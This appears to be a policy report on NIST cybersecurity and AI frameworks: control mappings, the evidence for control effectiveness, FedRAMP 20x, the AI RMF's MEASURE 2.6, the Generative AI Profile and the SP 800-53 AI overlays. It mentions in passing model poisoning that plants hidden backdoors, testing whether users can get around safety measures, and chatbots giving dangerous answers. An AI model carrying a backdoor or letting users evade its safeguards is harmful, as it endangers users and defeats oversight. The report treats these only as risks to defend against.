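The quality of any reference depends on who made it. Scarfone and colleagues warn that experts may bring their own perspectives to a mapping without writing them down, and that later users may understand the same concepts quite differently. They recommend that mappers record who the mapping is for and what it should help those people do. They also suggest that other experts review a sample before the work continues, to reduce individual bias.

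Mappers also have to decide which relationships to leave out. Scarfone and colleagues advise recording only the strongest direct relationships, because a mapping that included every faint connection would be useless. So if a mapping doesn't link an outcome to a control, the two may still be related, and the mapper may have found the connection too weak to list.

Outcomes and controls also differ in their level of detail, which makes them hard to link. Keller and colleagues compare a CSF outcome on managing identities and credentials with IA-7, which covers how users prove their identity to a cryptographic module, a component that performs encryption. IA-7 specifies only a small part of what the outcome covers. An organization that followed only the reference to IA-7 would secure access to its encryption components but would not address other parts of the outcome, such as former employees'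 passwords.

A mapper can add a score from 0 to 10 for the strength of a relationship. NIST doesn't prescribe a method for calculating it, but suggests 10 for "equal", 0 for "not related to" and a score in between for the other relationships, depending on whether the elements are more alike than different. Mappers don't always keep to this scale. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2026), which covers the AI RMF, gives one "subset of" relationship a 10, although NIST's suggested maximum for a subset is 9.

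NIST's scoring guidance may also encourage generous judgments. It advises mappers to choose the strictest rationale that applies, but also to choose the rationale and relationship that maximize the score. These instructions conflict for the two outcomes on credentials. The strictest rationale, syntactic, gives "intersects with" and a score of perhaps 9, while the semantic rationale gives "equal" and a 10. A vendor that wants its product to look close to a NIST framework can cite the second instruction to justify the higher score.

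NIST also suggests using AI tools to compare frameworks. Its draft quick-start guide proposes that such tools could perform "accurate crosswalks based on validated NIST relationships". But the catalog's unilateral references are not validated, so a tool that draws on all of them would repeat any mistakes in them. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 Informative References Quick-Start Guide* (2026), a notice announcing the final version in August, adds the condition that users continuously evaluate and improve the tools.

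### AI documents in NIST's reference tools

NIST keeps the text of its frameworks in the Cybersecurity and Privacy Reference Tool (CPRT), which it launched in May 2022, according to NIST's *Program News*. Users can browse the documents element by element and download them as data. CPRT is a separate project from OLIR, so a document can be in CPRT without having any references in the OLIR catalog. NIST's *Roadmap* (2022), last updated in February 2026, still places CPRT in the first of three phases. NIST had planned the second phase for late 2023 and left new tools for crosswalks between its data and industry's to the third.

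This makes it harder to tell what NIST has done for AI. In the draft quick-start guide, NIST lists the AI RMF among the reference data that users can relate to other documents with CPRT, OLIR and a third tool for the CSF. It also lists its AI overlays for SP 800-53 and its Cyber AI Profile, which applies the CSF to AI. It does not say which tool covers which document, or name any of these three documents as a focal or reference document in the OLIR catalog.

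NIST's *National Online Informative References Program* (2020), a web page last updated in July 2026, gives four examples of focal documents, the documents to which outside experts can map their own: CSF 1.1, the Privacy Framework, SP 800-53 and a report on connected devices. None is about AI, but this is weak evidence that the catalog has no AI documents, because the list is incomplete and out of date. It omits CSF 2.0, which Keller and colleagues were already describing as a focal document in 2024.

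Adding the AI RMF as a focal document would take little technical work. NIST would need a spreadsheet of the framework's 72 subcategories, and outside experts could then fill in the controls they thought relevant. Some already publish mappings in NIST's format on their own websites. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2026), for example, uses a NIST profile for generative AI as the focal document. Anyone can use the format without submitting the result to NIST, so customers who receive such a mapping should ask whether it has been through NIST's screening and the 30 days of public comment.

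## What is known about whether cybersecurity controls work

An assessor who checks a company against CM-08 learns whether the control is present (the company has an inventory) and whether it works as specified (the inventory matches a scan of the network), but not whether it reduces the company's losses. Finding that out requires comparing losses at many organizations that keep good inventories with losses at many that don't, and accounting for other differences between the two groups.

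For a long time, hardly anyone could say whether cybersecurity controls work. Agrafiotis, Creese and colleagues complained in *The Relative Effectiveness of widely used Risk Controls* (2016) that there was generally no framework for quantifying the benefits of controls that experts regard as essential. By then, federal agencies had been using SP 800-53 for about a decade. Woods and Böhme reviewed the academic studies of cyber losses in *SoK* (2021) and, according to a later review, *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), found that the evidence could not yet show which security measures reduce harm. More evidence has come in since, mostly from insurers.

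### Coverage on paper

The easiest way to evaluate a set of controls is to compare it with a list of known attacks. The usual list is ATT&CK, a public collection of attackers' techniques maintained by MITRE, a US nonprofit. For the first version of its Community Defense Model, CIS picked five major types of attack, listed the techniques each one requires, and identified which of its safeguards counter them. With the second version, CIS (2021) reported that the CIS Controls defend against 86% of the techniques in ATT&CK. For ransomware, the basic set of safeguards covers 78% of the techniques and the full set covers 92%, according to Government Technology's *CIS Releases New Data Road Maps to Guide Cyber Upgrades*.

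The share of ransomware attacks that the basic set would stop could be higher or lower than 78%. An attacker strings several techniques together, so blocking one may stop the whole attack, but the attacker may also switch to a technique that the safeguards don't cover. CIS also scored the safeguards on the assumption that they work.

Such and colleagues (2019) tested the controls in Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme that certifies organizations on five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and security updates. They drew 200 known software vulnerabilities at random and checked them against the networks of hypothetical small firms. According to Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), the five controls fully dealt with 69% of the 137 vulnerabilities that affected at least one firm, and partly dealt with another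 29%. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* raises two objections. The researchers assumed that firms install updates promptly, which many don't. They also chose vulnerabilities at random, whereas attackers choose the ones worth the effort and only ever exploit about 5% of all vulnerabilities.

Studying real breaches avoids the second problem. For *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) obtained a security company's reports on 50 breaches and had enough detail to reconstruct 45. They drew each one as a fault tree, a diagram that traces the damage back through the events that led to it, and marked where a control could have interrupted those events. Firewalls and secure configuration were relevant in 39 of the breaches, and security updates in 19.

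In the opening phase of the attacks, the five controls alone would have been enough in 17 of the 45 cases. The other 28 also required measures outside the scheme, such as staff training or logging. Counting only the lowest level of the tree within that phase raises the 17 to 25, so the result depends a good deal on the counting rule. The researchers also knew how each attack had gone, which makes it easier to spot the control that would have stopped it. The sample includes only successful breaches, so it contains no attacks that the controls stopped.

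### What insurers' claims add

Insurers know which customers suffered a loss and often know something about those customers' security. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* reviews 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from universities, and draws heavily on insurers' data. All the studies cover real organizations facing real attackers. The reviewers extracted 128 variables. Because effect sizes weren't comparable across studies, they looked for measures that repeatedly ranked near the top.

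The two that did were reducing the attack surface (the parts of a system that an outsider can reach), for instance by closing unused network ports, and installing security updates quickly. The insurance broker Marsh made the widest comparison of controls by linking organizations' questionnaire answers to their claims. A higher figure in the table means a larger reduction in claim frequency.

| Control | What it involves | Marsh's figure |
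|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Removing or locking down features that attackers could use | 5.58 |
| Privileged access management | Restricting administrators' accounts | 2.92 |
| Endpoint monitoring | Watching laptops and servers for signs of attack | 2.23 |
| Cybersecurity training | Teaching staff to recognize attacks | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | Blocking suspicious messages | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | Asking for a second proof of identity besides a password | 1.44 |

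Multi-factor authentication, in the last row, ranked lowest of the 11 controls that Marsh tested, even though Microsoft found that it cut the risk of account takeover by 99%. The reviewers suggest that organizations may roll it out inconsistently. If a company protected 999 accounts but forgot an old administrator's account, an attacker could still get in through that account. Marsh's clients may also face more capable attackers than the average Microsoft user does. Under either explanation, a control can work almost perfectly where it is installed and still do much less to protect the organization as a whole.

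Marsh tested each control separately, so the result for hardening, like every other row, may also reflect other things that careful companies do. In another study in the review, companies with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom in 69% of ransomware cases, against 81% for companies without it. A second proof of identity does nothing to restore encrypted files, so companies that adopt it are probably better prepared in general. The bias can also run the other way. Banks invest heavily in security and still suffer many attacks because criminals want their money, so a naive comparison could make security look harmful.

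Among companies that host websites, size, measured by the number of addresses and domains they managed, explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and tens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

The claims data for Cyber Essentials have the same weakness. Pye Tait Consulting cites a government figure, based on 2022 data, that certified organizations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same insurance policy. On the day the evaluation came out, a minister put the reduction at 92% and said the government could now "prove" that the scheme works, according to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*. But The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* noted that fewer than 1% of eligible organizations held a certificate, and those that sought one may have been more careful to begin with.

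Pye Tait surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organizations that had never held one. The holders rated their worry about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, and the others rated theirs at 3.7. Pye Tait couldn't match the two groups in detail, so it is unclear whether the scheme made its users worry or worried firms joined the scheme. The users also thought they would very likely have adopted the controls without the scheme. If so, the certificate accounts for less of the 80% than it appears to, though the controls themselves might account for all of it.

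Comparing an organization with its own past removes some of these differences. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) compared organizations' results before and after the dates on which they changed their controls. Four financial organizations improved by only 4–9%. The researchers think this is because banking and payment-card rules had already forced strict controls on them. If so, extra controls help less at organizations that already have many. The small improvements are equally consistent with new controls that did very little. Attackers can also change their habits between the two periods.

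*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI, reports that among the 20 largest US groups selling cyber insurance, the best quarter had loss ratios (roughly, claims as a share of premiums) averaging 29% below the market. It credits this partly to the controls these insurers require and the advice they give, but also to careful selection of customers. Turning away risky firms lowers an insurer's own losses without making anyone safer. Most scholars remain skeptical that cyber insurers reduce harm, in part because insurance can encourage criminals.

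The evidence is decent for a few measures, above all hardening and prompt updates, and thin for most of SP 800-53. This is partly because researchers can observe some controls more easily than others. An outsider can scan a company for open ports but can't see how it screens its staff, so a control with no evidence behind it may still work.

### The case against checklists

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* concludes that how an organization implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. The reviewers doubt that requiring specific controls will reduce risk. Their best predictors describe the actual state of a system. For example, the insurer Coalition found that customers running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to file a claim. Coalition could not have identified those customers by checking whether they had a written policy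 on replacing old software.

This counts most against controls that an organization can satisfy with a document. It counts less against CM-08, because an assessor can check the inventory against the machines. But the assessment process can reward paperwork even when the control is well written. FedRAMP (2025) described its own traditional review as "onerous" and "paperwork-based". In *What's Changing in 2026*, FedRAMP abolished plans of action and milestones for cloud providers, because providers had mostly used them to live with known weaknesses for long periods. FedRAMP was promoting a replacement at the time, so it had a reason to criticize the old process, but it had also seen many more of these plans than most critics.

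Defenders of catalogs can reply that cybersecurity has a way of finding and correcting bad controls. Software updates are the best example. A rule to install every update within a fixed number of days would waste effort on the 95% of vulnerabilities that attackers never use. The US government pays for a shared catalog of vulnerabilities, and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists those that attackers are known to have exploited, so a security team can start there. The reviewers suggest that this support may partly explain why prompt updating does so well in the data.

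Feedback from attacks also influences the rules. FedRAMP (2026) lists a February notice about a CISA emergency directive on flaws in Cisco network systems, and a June notice about a CISA directive to prioritize updates by risk. Neither directive needed a controlled trial to justify it, because attackers had shown where the problem was. This feedback is much weaker for controls against attacks that are rare or that victims don't notice.

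### FedRAMP 20x

20x is FedRAMP's replacement for Rev5, a process in which cloud providers write accounts of how they meet the SP 800-53 controls. Under 20x, providers report on Key Security Indicators, which FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* describes as measurable validation that protections are working in operation. FedRAMP argued that the law requires it to automate the assessments themselves, so software that only wrote the old documents faster would not have been enough.

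FedRAMP's *Policy and Inventory* (2026) calls for providers to generate real-time lists of all their information resources automatically and on demand, using authoritative sources. It lists CM-08 and six other SP 800-53 entries as related controls. In the earlier example, an assessor found six test servers missing from an inventory that the agency reviewed quarterly. An automatic inventory drawn from the cloud platform's own records would probably have included them from the day the team started them.

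Other indicators are harder to measure. One on the same page is that providers persistently review and demonstrate executive support for their security goals, which would be hard to check with a script.

The indicators read more like outcomes than controls. FedRAMP has also removed most of the values it used to fill in for SP 800-53's blanks and now expects providers to set their own. Each indicator still lists related SP 800-53 controls, but assessors have more to decide. FedRAMP (2026) acknowledged in its review of the second pilot that assessors were unsure how deeply to test. Reviews went faster when providers had clearly defined what would count as a failure. According to *FedRAMP 20x Reshapes Federal Cloud Certification*, a summary by the vendor Bright Defense, providers seeking Class C certification, roughly the old moderate level, must check each indicator with at least two automated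 methods and supply at least six months of past results.

FedRAMP 20x is past its pilots but still small. In the first pilot, in 2025, FedRAMP received 26 complete submissions and finished reviewing 13, according to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*. In June 2026 it opened 20x to providers generally under a new set of rules, announced in *Propelling Change* (2026). By early November it had granted seven full certifications in Class A, a new entry level, and one in Class C, which went to the AI company Perplexity. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, also counted nearly 100 products in process and more than two dozen with pilot certifications, including OpenAI's ChatGPT. No product yet had a full certification in Class B or Class D, the equivalents of the old low and high levels. FedRAMP will take no new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027, and existing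 Rev5 certifications will last until at least the end of 2028.

20x should give agencies better and more current information about whether a control is working. There has been little time to find out whether certified services suffer fewer breaches, because the first full certifications date from August 2026.

### What it is fair to ask of AI controls

It would be unfair to demand proof that an AI control reduces losses before anyone adopts it. SP 800-53 had been in use for sixteen years when Woods and Böhme looked for such proof for cybersecurity controls and couldn't find it. Few people would say that agencies should have waited for that proof before using the catalog.

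Whoever proposes an AI control should name the failure it is meant to prevent and state in advance what would show that it isn't working. It is fair to ask for this because the better cybersecurity controls already have it. The control should also be tested across the whole organization, because of what happened with multi-factor authentication. A developer whose filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests in its main chatbot might discover that an older product running the same model has no filter.

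Developers and their customers should also record incidents in enough detail to compare those who used a control with those who didn't. The cybersecurity industry was slow to do this. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts cyber insurance's learning curve at three decades and argues that, with good coordination, AI insurers could learn faster.

How much evidence to require at the start should depend on how soon mistakes would be noticed and how much damage they would do first. If a customer-service chatbot promises refunds the company doesn't owe, the company will hear about it within days and can change the control. Much as with software updates, a plausible control with modest evidence is good enough in that case. But a developer trying to stop its model from helping someone make a biological weapon would have few past cases to learn from, and one failure could be catastrophic. Nearly all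 the evidence for such a control has to come from tests before release, so the developer has to show that the tests measure the right thing.

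## The AI RMF: suggested actions where the controls would be

Under MEASURE 2.6 of the AI RMF, an organization has to demonstrate that an AI system is safe before deploying it. The Playbook and the generative AI profile that NIST published in July 2024 offer advice rather than controls, so the organization has to decide on the threshold, test, schedule and evidence itself.

Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, each sell a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. Alder's written risk tolerance is "low". Before launch, one of its engineers asked the chatbot 200 questions and found no dangerous answers. He plans to repeat the test every year. Birch's tolerance is one dangerous answer in 1,000. Its pharmacists wrote 3,000 questions, graded the answers and also found no dangerous ones. They repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes.

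### MEASURE 2.6 in the framework

NIST packed five expectations into the three sentences of MEASURE 2.6.

| Expectation | What an assessor could check | What NIST left undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Regular evaluation for the safety risks identified under Map | Dated test reports, compared with the list of risks | How often, and how thoroughly |
| A demonstration that the system is safe | A written argument with test results | Which tests, which pass mark, and who judges |
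| Remaining risk within the organization's tolerance | A written tolerance and an estimate of the risk | The tolerance, its unit, and how to estimate the risk |
| An ability to fail safely, particularly beyond the system's knowledge limits | A live demonstration | What counts as failing safely, and where the limits are |
| Metrics for reliability and robustness, real-time monitoring and response times | Records for each metric | Any required values |

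Alder and Birch can both produce evidence for every row, but the evidence is very different. If a chatbot gives dangerous answers at a rate *p*, the chance that it answers *n* independent questions without giving one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so if none of the *n* answers is dangerous, any higher rate is implausible. The limit is about 15 dangerous answers in every 1,000 for Alder and about one in 1,000 for Birch, which just meets Birch's tolerance. These limits hold only if the pharmacists' questions resemble the ones that patients ask.

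Nobody can show that Alder has exceeded its tolerance, because "low" doesn't rule out any particular rate.

A company can also leave out MEASURE 2.6. NIST writes that the framework's actions are not a checklist and accepts that some organizations will use only some of the subcategories. The AI RMF has no baselines like those for SP 800-53, so the company doesn't have to justify the omission.

### Seven actions in the Playbook

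Each Playbook entry has an explanation, suggested actions, questions for the organization to answer in its documentation, and further reading. For MEASURE 2.6, NIST suggests seven actions and five questions.

The longest action is to measure performance thoroughly in development, in deployment and under stress. Its five steps include recreating the conditions of past incidents and documenting where the system has failed safely. The organization should monitor the system in real time, collect statistics such as injuries and downtime, and widen the range of conditions in which the system can fail safely. It should also rehearse its response to incidents and keep comparing its results with its risk tolerance. The seventh action is to consult the Manage function.

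The rehearsal comes closest to a control. An assessor could ask Alder for the date of its last drill and how long the team took to switch the chatbot off. NIST would need to add only two blanks, one for how often the organization rehearses and one for the longest acceptable response time.

Stress-testing a system "beyond known limitations" is much harder to convert. An engineer can test a pump beyond its limits by raising the pressure, but nobody has a list of all the ways a patient might phrase a question that the chatbot will get wrong. NIST also suggests chaos engineering, which means deliberately breaking parts of a system to see how the rest responds. The further reading includes Netflix's Chaos Monkey, a tool that shuts down servers at random. Alder could use it to test whether the chatbot stays online when a server fails, but not whether the chatbot's advice about blood thinners is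 safe.

One of the five questions is whether the organization has ensured that independent third parties can audit the system. A company can truthfully answer yes without hiring an auditor. Under MEASURE 1.3, regular assessments involve internal experts who were not front-line developers "and/or independent assessors", so using a colleague from another team is enough to meet it.

The neighboring entries are no more specific. NIST suggests 48 actions from MEASURE 2.3 to MEASURE 2.7, and none has a numerical threshold or a fixed interval. Some are still good advice. Under MEASURE 2.5, NIST suggests using confidence intervals and documenting how the organization measures construct validity. A company that did both would notice that 200 questions is a small sample, though NIST doesn't specify how many would be enough.

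### 212 actions in the Generative AI Profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as the Generative AI Profile or NIST AI 600-1, adapts the AI RMF to systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST wrote it under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It covers 12 risks:

- easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
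- confabulation, or confidently stated falsehoods
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- breaches of data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenization
- human-AI configuration, which includes over-reliance on a system and emotional entanglement with it
- information integrity, which includes misinformation and disinformation
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
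- untraceable or badly vetted components from suppliers

NIST included only risks for which it had evidence at the time and left out speculative ones from more advanced systems. Its evidence on some of the 12 risks is now old. On biological weapons, for instance, it cited research from 2023 and 2024 in which language models gave little more help than a search engine.

The Profile has 212 suggested actions, each tagged with one or more of the risks.

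| Function | Subcategories in the AI RMF | Subcategories with actions in the Profile | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | 15 | 58 |
| Map | 18 | 9 | 39 |
| Measure | 22 | 16 | 72 |
| Manage | 13 | 9 | 43 |
| All four | 72 | 49 | 212 |

The Profile's working group covered only four topics: governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure, and content provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from). This narrow scope explains some odd choices. Under MEASURE 2.7, on security and resilience, one action is to survey users about their satisfaction with AI-generated content. MAP 1.5, on setting a risk tolerance, has no actions at all, although MEASURE 2.6 depends on that tolerance.

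For MEASURE 2.6 itself, there are seven.

| Action | What an assessor could check | What NIST left undefined |
|---|---|---|
| MS-2.6-001: Assess harm to people exposed to explicit, offensive or violent material during training and maintenance | A written assessment | How much exposure is too much |
| MS-2.6-002: Assess the training data for bias, privacy violations, CBRN information and other problems | Results of a data review | How much data to sample, and what level is acceptable |
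| MS-2.6-003: Re-evaluate the safety features of fine-tuned (further trained) models when risk exceeds the tolerance | Test reports | How to find out that risk exceeds the tolerance before re-evaluating |
| MS-2.6-004: Review outputs, including code, for validity and safety | Review records | How many outputs, and who reviews them |
| MS-2.6-005: Verify that the system can monitor its outputs and recover from errors | A demonstration | Which errors, and how fast |
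| MS-2.6-006: Verify that the system properly handles queries that could lead to misuse, such as cyberattacks | Records of test queries | Which queries, and what counts as proper |
| MS-2.6-007: Regularly evaluate whether users could get around the safety measures | Dated test reports | How often, and how hard the testers should try |

These actions are more specific about dangers than the Playbook is. An assessor could cite MS-2.6-007 if Birch had never tried to trick its chatbot into giving dangerous advice, but she couldn't use it to show that an afternoon of trying was too little.

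An action under a different subcategory, GV-1.3-002, comes closer to what MEASURE 2.6 needs. In it, NIST suggests setting minimum thresholds for performance and reviewing them as part of the decision to deploy. An assessor could ask for the threshold, the measured result and the date of approval, much as she asks for the review frequency under CM-08. Birch could provide all three. Alder couldn't, but it might say that the action doesn't apply to it, because NIST lets each organization decide which actions do.

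In *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, the AI policy institute GovAI pointed out that organizations couldn't yet carry out some of the actions because the technology wasn't ready, including several that relied on ways to identify AI-generated content. It recommended sorting the actions by the maturity of the technology they need. The final Profile doesn't do this, so a reader can't easily tell an established practice from a research problem.

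### Why NIST set no thresholds

In the Profile, NIST calls information security "a mature field with widely accepted and standardized practices" but refers to the "generally immature state of the science of AI measurement and safety". It also warns that tests written for people, such as professional licensing exams, don't guarantee that a system is valid or reliable in the same field. If Alder's chatbot passed a pharmacist's licensing exam, Alder would still not know how the chatbot handles a confused patient.

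The AI RMF itself is similarly frank. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), an excerpt from the framework, gives several reasons why AI risk is hard to measure:

- A system may behave differently in the laboratory and in the real world.
- The developer of a model and the company deploying it may use different metrics, and the developer may not disclose its own.
- A system that takes over human work needs a human baseline for comparison, which is hard to establish because AI systems perform tasks differently from people.

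NIST adds that a risk nobody can measure properly isn't necessarily high or low. So neither Alder nor its critics can use the lack of a good test as evidence that the risk is low or high.

NIST also declined to prescribe a risk tolerance, because the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on the use. A chatbot that recommends films can be wrong far more often than one that advises on blood thinners. In the Playbook, NIST directs organizations to existing rules and professional standards for their tolerances. Where none exist, organizations can base their risk response plans on established practices such as model risk management, which banks use to check their financial models. NIST concedes in the framework that until the problem of specifying tolerances is solved, there may be contexts where "a risk management framework is not yet readily applicable".

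This is a good reason not to choose one number for everyone, but a weaker reason to accept "low" as an answer. NIST could let each organization choose the value but require it to state the rate, what it counts as a failure and how it measured the rate. NIST already does something similar with the blanks in SP 800-53.

The immature state of measurement is a better defense of NIST's caution. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI systems after deployment and reviewed the literature. In the resulting report, NIST (2026) described best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as nascent. In late November, NIST was still seeking comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about how to measure uplift, the extra ability people gain from using an AI system. NIST could hardly have written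 a detailed control for either subject in 2023.

### The crosswalks

An organization could compensate for the AI RMF's lack of controls by following links to controls published by others. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists 12 entries that link the AI RMF to other documents. NIST provided three, and the rest came from companies, standards bodies, a university center and agencies in Japan, Singapore and South Korea. None of the 12 links the AI RMF to SP 800-53.

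Before listing a crosswalk, NIST staff check that it reflects the AI RMF accurately, isn't an advertisement and links to a free online resource. They evidently don't apply the last condition strictly, since ISO sells most of the standards on the list. NIST doesn't mention checking whether a crosswalk reflects the other document accurately. It also doesn't mention a public comment period or a duty to maintain the crosswalk, both of which the OLIR program has.

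The entry most relevant to controls is *NIST AI RMF to ISO/IEC FDIS 42001 AI Management system Crosswalk*, which Microsoft provided. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organization, and companies can be certified against it. Microsoft used the final draft of the standard. The crosswalk lists AI RMF subcategories in the left column and the numbers and titles of ISO clauses in the right. It is a concept crosswalk because it doesn't specify the type of any relationship.

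Microsoft links MEASURE 2.6 to four ISO entries, which cover recording event logs, operation and monitoring, verification and validation, and AI risk assessment. If Alder were certified, a hospital could use these links to decide which of Alder's documents to ask for. But it couldn't conclude that a company with all four in place had shown its system to be safe. For GOVERN 1.6, the AI inventory, Microsoft lists five entries on documenting resources such as data, tools and staff, but none has a title about an inventory of AI systems.

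Some of the ISO titles are also wrong. B.2.2 is "AI policy" in several rows but "Customers" in the row for MAP 1.4, and B.3.2 is "AI roles and responsibilities" in one row and "Management review inputs" in another. A reader can quickly correct these by checking the standard, but software that relied on the titles might not.

Three crosswalks from INCITS, a US standards committee for information technology, are coarser. *ISO/IEC 42005 to NIST AI RMF Crosswalk* links a standard on assessing the impact of AI systems to the framework's categories. *Crosswalk NIST AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC 23894:2023* links guidance on AI risk management to whole functions, so someone looking for help with MEASURE 2.6 would have to start from everything listed beside Measure. *Crosswalk between NIST AI RMF 1.0 and ISO/IEC 5338:2023* uses prose and a diagram to describe what the framework has in common with two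 standards on building and using AI. None of the three maps a single AI outcome to a single control, as NIST's references map ID.AM-01 to CM-08.

### The revision

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) scheduled a formal review for no later than 2028. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to revise the framework by removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. By late 2026 NIST was revising the framework but hadn't released a new version, and it planned to update the Playbook once the revision was done.

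The requested deletions could affect GOVERN 3, on workforce diversity, and perhaps MEASURE 2.12, on environmental impact. In the Profile, only four of the 212 actions have the environmental tag, while dozens have the information integrity tag. The Action Plan's instruction doesn't call for thresholds, assessment procedures or a catalog, so NIST could carry it out in full without changing MEASURE 2.6.

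A separate project may offer more. In April 2026, NIST issued a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page last updated in September 2026, still listed the project as a concept note. A profile for one sector can be more specific than the AI RMF because many of its users face the same dangers and already follow the same safety rules. For example, a water utility can specify fairly precisely that, for a system controlling its pumps, failing safely means the pumps keep running at a safe setting and an operator takes over. NIST could turn that definition into a testable requirement, though a profile doesn't have to include such requirements.

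### What alignment is worth

Martin Stanley, who worked on the Profile at NIST, said that organizations can tailor the AI RMF's functions to their own missions and that NIST's "flexible and tailorable and adaptable guidance" suits a field that is still evolving (GovCIO Media & Research, *NIST Says Risk Management is Central to Generative AI Adoption*).

The framework is still useful to organizations. Under GOVERN 2.3, executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, so Alder's engineer shouldn't decide alone whether 200 questions are enough. One action in the Profile is to plan how to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk. A hospital choosing between the two chatbots can ask both companies for their evidence on MEASURE 2.6, and it would see that Alder had much less than Birch.

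All of this helps people who read the files, but a customer who sees only the words "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" learns almost nothing, because Alder and Birch can both use that phrase. NIST acknowledges in its guidance that using the AI RMF alone won't create the accountability or incentives that effective risk management needs.

Texas has nevertheless given alignment with the framework some legal effect. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. As passed, it prohibits, among other things, developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and penalties are up to $200,000 for each violation that a company can't cure. A company has a defense if it discovers the violation through an internal review and "substantially complies"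 with the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile, or with another nationally or internationally recognized framework for managing AI risk.

The act doesn't define substantial compliance, and the Profile offers little help. NIST never meant all 212 actions to apply to everyone, so counting the ones a company had taken would be a poor test. NIST also didn't rank them, so a court couldn't use the Profile to tell whether the company had taken the important ones. Alder could submit a policy for each action it considered applicable and argue that it had complied.

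By comparison, Ohio's cybersecurity law has since 2018 given businesses a defense against some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programs reasonably conform to a recognized framework. The recognized frameworks include the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), SP 800-53 and the assessment procedures for SP 800-53. An Ohio court that found the CSF too general could consult the SP 800-53 controls and the procedures for testing them. A Texas court that found the Profile too general would have no comparable NIST catalog to consult.

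The defense for following the Profile will probably decide few Texas cases. The act covers mainly intentional wrongdoing, and companies get 60 days to cure a violation before the attorney general can sue. A company that discovers a violation through its own testing, including attempts to break the system, has a defense without following any framework. But because the act refers to the most recent version of the Profile, NIST can change the Texas standard by editing its own document. If NIST removed the actions on misinformation, companies in Texas would no longer need them for the Profile defense, without a vote by the state legislature.

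The attorney general can also demand information about a system under investigation, including its known limitations and the metrics the company uses to evaluate it. He could therefore learn that Alder asked 200 questions and Birch asked 3,000, but neither the act nor the Profile sets a required number.

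## Extending SP 800-53 to AI systems: the NIST overlays and the Cyber AI Profile

Security is the part of AI risk for which NIST already has a catalog. An AI system runs on servers, reads files and has user accounts, so the controls in SP 800-53 apply to it much as they do to a payroll system. But NIST wrote most of them with ordinary software in mind. A team that followed them could easily forget to protect its training data or its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

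NIST is writing AI overlays for SP 800-53 and an AI profile of the Cybersecurity Framework, called the Cyber AI Profile. NIST's *Reflections First Cyber AI Profile Workshop* reports that several discussions at the April 2025 workshop stressed the need for guidance on implementing controls for AI systems.

### Five overlays

NIST proposed the overlays in a concept paper in August 2025. It called the project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until 20 October 2026, when the federal renaming turned it into Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five use cases:

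- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, such as a system that scores loan applications
- using a single AI agent, which takes actions with limited human supervision
- using several agents that work together
- developing AI systems

Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, noted that existing guidelines are often very high-level and that users need ones "that can be consistently assessed". They expected AI controls to be largely similar to those for any software, and expected that assessors could reuse the procedures in SP 800-53A.

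To build an overlay, NIST picks a use case, assesses its cybersecurity risks, selects and tailors controls, and looks for gaps between those controls and the ones an organization already has. One example is model poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model to make it misbehave or to plant a hidden backdoor. NIST lists 11 candidate controls for this risk, all of them already in the SP 800-53 catalog, including AC-06 on least privilege, CM-03 on approving changes and SI-07 on detecting tampering.

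Existing controls can do a lot to protect AI systems. If only two engineers can overwrite the model file, and software raises an alarm when the file changes, an outsider will find it hard to swap in a corrupted copy. Neither measure helps if the engineers train the model on data that someone else has poisoned.

### Two controls from the outline

The most detailed text so far is an annotated outline that NIST (2026) issued in January for the predictive AI overlay. Its two examples are a model that uses sensor readings to predict when equipment will fail and one that screens job applicants' résumés.

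NIST assumed that an organization using the overlay has already implemented the moderate baseline of SP 800-53, though it asked reviewers to suggest alternatives. This assumption keeps the overlay short, but a small company that has not implemented the baseline's 287 entries would have a lot to do before it could make much use of the overlay.

The outline has 11 worked entries, five of which are already in the moderate baseline. It lists another 48 candidates, including output filtering and automatic voltage controls. The table shows what NIST did with two of the 11 worked entries.

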